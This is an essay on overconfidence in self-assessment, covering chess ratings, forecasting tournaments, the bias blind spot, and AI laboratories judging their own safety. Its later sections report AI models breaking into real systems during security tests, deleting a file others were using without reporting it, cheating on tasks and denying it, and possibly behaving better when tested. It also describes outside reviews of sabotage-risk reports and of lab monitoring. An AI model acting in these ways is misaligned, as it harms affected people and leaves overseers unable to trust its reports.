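Tournament chess players have a public rating, called Elo, that changes with their results, so any overconfidence they show is hard to blame on missing information. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for 18.8 years on average. The players claimed their true ability was 89 points above their rating.

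In the Elo system, a player who is d points stronger than an opponent should score an average of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw worth half a point. For 89 points this is about 0.63, where an equal opponent should hold the player to 0.5. Heck and colleagues describe this as outscoring an equal by "nearly 2 to 1", though 5 to 3 is closer. About 60% of players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*.

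Some players really are underrated, such as children who are improving faster than their ratings. But a year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed. A year may be too short for people who play little, so some of the others could still have been right about their strength. Underrating can't so easily explain the overconfidence of the group as a whole, because ratings depend on results against other rated players. If everyone were really 89 points stronger, they would still score 50% against one another and their ratings wouldn't change. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top players were calibrated.

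Even after nearly two decades of exact feedback, chess players judged their own skill less accurately than a group of volunteers forecast events involving Taiwan and the next pope. One possible reason is that the forecasting tournament scored the volunteers' claims, while a chess rating is based on a player's moves, so players lose no points for overestimating themselves.

Lack of feedback can't be the whole reason for overconfidence, because the psychologist Daniel Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, also found it among bridge players who got feedback on their predictions. For two months, players at a local club predicted their results before each session and learned afterward how they had done. They knew how good they were relative to the others and remembered their past results without bias, but they still predicted better results than they got, especially the weaker players.

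Feedback doesn't clearly explain the forecasters' success either. They were well calibrated from the start, and those with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. In the experiment, an hour of instruction helped forecasters estimate the probabilities of outside events, and so did working with people who asked for reasons. It is unknown whether either would help people judge their own rank.

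Some people give up on a project after a blunt outside assessment. A Canadian program grades inventions for a small fee, and of 411 projects given its lowest grade, five reached the market and none succeeded. Kahneman describes research by Thomas Åstebro showing that about half the inventors gave up after a grade that clearly predicted failure. But 47% continued after being told their project was hopeless, and on average they doubled their losses before quitting.

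### How long a record must be

Even a forecaster who wants to know her rank may not be able to find it in her scores. Suppose two people give probabilities q and r for the same event. The difference between their scores on that question is

(q − X)² − (r − X)² = (q − r)(q + r − 2X).

Only X is left to chance. If the event's true probability is p, the variance of this difference is 4p(1 − p)(q − r)², which is never more than (q − r)². Over N independent questions, then, the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores is at most δ/√N, where δ is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between their probabilities. By the usual standard, a gap stands out from luck when it exceeds two standard deviations. A gap of g therefore needs about

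N = 4δ²/g²

questions. If their probabilities typically differ by 0.1, the requirement is as follows.

| Gap in average Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 400 |
| 0.005 | 1,600 |

A forecaster who knew every true probability would be expected to beat a decent one, who was typically off by 10 percentage points, by 0.01, and it can take 400 questions to show that gap. At a hundred questions a year, showing a gap of 0.005 would take sixteen years. The average person in the Good Judgment data answered 65 questions, enough to reveal a gap of about 0.025. The formula overstates the number of questions needed when events are very likely or very unlikely, because luck matters less, but understates it when several questions are about the same war or election, because they are not independent.

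MacKay won his mathematics department's forecasting tournament for the 2010 World Cup. Over 64 matches, his score was 0.002 better than that of the runner-up, who had been copying bookmakers' odds. MacKay concludes that he probably got lucky.

Finding the best forecaster in a large field is harder than comparing two people. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments of 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate, and the most accurate contestant never won. The best contestants gave nearly the same probabilities and so scored nearly the same, while a few of the many worse ones happened to err toward what actually happened. When Aldous made the whole field less accurate, better forecasters won more often. His model assumes that contestants'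 errors are independent, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong together.

Forecasting tournaments can identify some skill. The Good Judgment Project put its top performers into elite teams each year, and these "superforecasters" stayed highly accurate over hundreds of new questions. Large differences also show up quickly. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of professionals beat a team of the best AI bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, which was clearly more than luck. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead was down to 0.26 points by summer 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

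### Forecasts of AI progress

A good record in one field may be a poor guide to skill in another. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity, including several about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of them concerned AI performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

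| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better, but they also thought each of the four outcomes unlikely. The four outcomes aren't separate tests of skill, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed them all. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so the experts didn't simply expect little from technology in general.

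An earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, covering 2021 to 2023, also found that forecasters underestimated AI. Machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters kept guessing too low, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters again underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took six to eighteen. Todd himself predicted slower progress than occurred. The company leaders did well, but this was a single period of fast progress, which makes anyone who habitually predicts fast progress look more accurate.

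The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a survey of predictions for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on AI test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. In spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

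In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. The most and least accurate forecasters were about equally worried, so the institute could not use short-term accuracy, as it had hoped, to judge whose views on long-term dangers to trust. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

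## How researchers and AI laboratories judge their own safety

The closest survey evidence on how AI researchers judge their own conduct comes from scientists in general. *Bounded research ethicality* (Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög, 2024) surveyed 11,050 researchers and doctoral students at Swedish universities, out of 33,290 invited. Respondents read eight rules of good research practice, such as reporting methods openly and declaring commercial interests, and compared themselves with other researchers in their field. About 44% said they followed good practice more than the others, 55% about as much, and fewer than 1% less.

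Lindkvist and colleagues' argument that researchers have inflated beliefs about themselves doesn't fit their data. They reason that a majority of a group can't be better than its median, but only 44% rated themselves better than their colleagues. Those ratings could be accurate if most researchers behave about equally well, a large minority behave better and almost none behave worse. The people who answered may also be more conscientious than the two thirds who didn't. Still, it is hard to believe that so few fall short of their colleagues, since other surveys find that questionable research practices are common.

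The answers about whole fields are harder to defend, because not every field can follow good practice more than the others do. Among respondents, 29% said their own field followed good practice more than other fields, and 8% said less. In all 38 subfields with at least 30 respondents, people on average rated their own field above the others, although in 16 of them the result could be due to chance.

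*The Researchers' View of Scientific Rigor* surveyed scientists who experiment on animals, and 44% said that their latest paper reported assigning animals to groups at random. Reviews of the literature found this in only 27% of papers. For calculating the sample size in advance, the figures were 18% and 0.5%. Careful researchers may have been more likely to respond, but that tendency would have to be very strong to explain the second gap. If it doesn't explain it, these researchers overestimated their own rigor, regardless of how they rated other researchers.

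### The bias blind spot

People may misjudge their own conduct because they don't notice what is biasing them. The bias blind spot is the belief that one is less biased than other people. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight well-known biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming circumstances for failure. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each one, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). In a second survey, 30 students compared themselves with their classmates and also rated three familiar failings: procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long work will take.

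| What students rated | Self | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Eight biases, compared with the average American | 5.31 | 6.75 |
| Eight biases, compared with classmates | 5.05 | 5.85 |
| Three familiar failings, compared with classmates | 5.68 | 5.05 |

The students did not claim to have fewer of the familiar failings than their classmates. Pronin and colleagues argue that people admit to failings they can notice. A procrastinator notices when she is late, but someone biased toward her own side feels that she is seeing the facts. In a third survey, 76 travelers at San Francisco's airport claimed to be less biased than other travelers only for biases that are hard to notice in oneself. Most of these biases were also the more embarrassing ones, so the survey couldn't separate lack of awareness from the wish to look good.

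Pronin and colleagues also tested whether people correct for the better-than-average effect once they know about it. Of 91 students, 79 rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on traits such as dependability and selfishness. They then read that 70–80% of people do this, and said how they thought objective measures would rate them. Of the 79, 19 expected a less flattering result. The other 60 said their ratings were accurate or too modest, although only about 45 of the 91 could be in the upper half.

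In their last experiment, the researchers gave pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence, then randomly told one student in each pair that he had done well and the other that he had done badly. Students who were told they had done well generally considered the test more valid. Students also thought the scores had influenced their partner's opinion of the test more than their own. Nearly all of this difference came from the students who were told they had done well, who thought their partners were making excuses.

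Pronin (2006) attributes the bias blind spot partly to introspection. People look for bias in themselves by examining their thoughts, but they judge others by what they do. Since bias mostly works unconsciously, they find no sign of it in their thoughts and conclude that they are unbiased. In later experiments by Pronin and Matthew Kugler, the blind spot remained even when observers had access to the thoughts of the person they were judging, so lack of such access does not fully explain it. It disappeared when participants learned beforehand how much of human judgment is unconscious.

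Richard West and colleagues reported in 2012 that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a larger bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. Some of their confidence may be deserved, because more able people are less prone to most cognitive biases. But people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

When researchers later repeated two of the original studies with 969 people, participants again rated themselves less biased than others. Unlike the Stanford students, they also claimed fewer everyday failings than others, which counts against the theory that people admit to failings they can notice. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that the ratings reveal much blindness. Its two experiments with 1,057 people found a strong blind spot, but the best-supported explanation was the way researchers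 ask about it. Someone who reads that psychologists have found a tendency in "people" may assume that the average person has it. Pronin and colleagues had noticed this problem and changed the wording to "some people" after their first survey. The gap between self and others was smaller in the second survey, but the comparison group had also changed.

### The argument for being at the frontier

Some AI companies justify building a technology they consider dangerous partly by comparing themselves with their rivals. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (2026) describes these companies' leaders as believing that they can't stop the race but can "race more safely than the competition".

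1. Others will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. A developer at the frontier can make the outcome safer, by studying the most advanced models and influencing other companies and governments.
3. We are more careful than whoever would otherwise be in our place.
4. The good we do this way outweighs the harm we do by speeding up the race.

The third step is the company's ranking of itself. A company could rank itself correctly and still be wrong to build the technology, for example if its progress makes everyone else speed up.

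Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, defended a version of this argument in an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He calls the strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic hopes to raise standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, which requires its own standards to be higher than the industry's. Amodei says this works far better if the company is at the frontier. Anthropic had made that point more bluntly in a public comment, "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the comment better.

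OpenAI similarly argued in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how the technology affects society. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first. But OpenAI would have to decide whether a rival fit that description, so keeping the promise also depends on how fairly it judges its rivals.

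Several companies can truthfully claim the third step at once, because it doesn't require a company to be the safest. If five companies differ in how careful they are, four are more careful than the least careful one. But it is hard to know who would take a company's place. If Anthropic closed, its researchers and customers might go to the next most careful developer, in which case comparing Anthropic with the least careful one would overstate its contribution.

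### Safer than others, or safe

A company can be right that it is safer than its rivals, which is a claim about placement, and still be wrong in its estimate that its own risk is low, because the whole industry may be reckless. In the summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, but gave no company better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

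Anthropic publishes estimates of its own risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models having aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice. If such misalignment has gone unnoticed, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

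METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of these reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' abilities were limited. It was more critical of a February 2026 report in which Anthropic rated the risk from AI automating research as very low. Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the model had already reached the ceiling of most relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees. METR did not think the original report adequately supported its conclusion.

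In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's view of Anthropic's August estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So Anthropic's estimate may have been right for a reason that will stop applying as its models improve.

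In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

These checks depend on what a company lets outsiders see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like its employees'. Anthropic could redact confidential information but could not veto their reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed the next month. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying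 it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is independent.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, that also allow OpenAI to redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

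Even preparing for an outside check can expose a mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

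### Comparing the laboratories

An outsider can check a company's claim to be safer than its rivals by giving all the companies' models the same test. The security company Gray Swan does this with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example in which a model that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

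| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so by this measure those companies would be right to think their models behave better than most. But Google's models differ from one another almost as much as the best and worst models overall, so it is risky to rank a company by any one model. The test also doesn't measure how careful a company is about security or about which models it builds.

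A good rank on one test doesn't make a model safe. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its own risk report, because its models may detect tests more often than it believes.

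### Whether laboratories overrate themselves

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and by its count more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The organizers object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that in February it dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause development. The statement doesn't claim that any rival is safer, so someone could sign it and still agree with Anthropic that it is more careful than its competitors.

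Amodei had already answered similar criticism in his October reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin's complaints included the dropped commitments, deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, and a letter to Congress attributing the hacking incidents to a misconfigured test. Anthropic later walked back the letter. Amodei defended dropping the commitments as necessary for flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, support for a California AI safety law, and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies.

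Two companies could each rank themselves safest and both be right, because "safe" can mean many things. A company that is good at preventing misuse can judge safety by that, a rival whose models rarely cheat can judge it by cheating, and each can believe it is ahead. This ambiguity is a good reason to suspect that companies overrate themselves, since the better-than-average effect is largest for vague traits.

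Unequal knowledge is a weaker reason to expect employees to overrate their own company's safety. They know its safeguards in detail but know very little about their rivals'. By Moore and Healy's reasoning, this can lead them to rank their company too high if its safeguards are better than they expected, but too low if they are worse. Employees also see their own company's failures but not those that rivals keep quiet about. People tend to rank themselves low at hard tasks, and the companies describe making advanced AI safe as very hard.

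Employees also choose where they work. People who think a company is careless are less likely to join it and more likely to leave. The staff of every laboratory could therefore believe their employer is the safest, even if nobody's opinion of it improved after joining. Most would still be wrong, because at most one laboratory can be the safest.

Companies' public statements about safety are poor evidence of what they believe, because a reputation for safety helps them recruit researchers and reassure governments. Actions that require sacrifices are better evidence, and Amodei relies on them. Mowshowitz agrees that the measures on Amodei's list required large sacrifices, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. A company can also make real sacrifices for safety and still overestimate how much they achieve.

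Nobody appears to have asked staff at several AI laboratories to rank their employers on safety, so it is unknown whether the better-than-average effect exists there or how large it is. The Swedish survey could show that researchers favor their own fields because it asked people in each field the same question. A similar survey of AI laboratories would need to define "safe" and ask about rivals by name.
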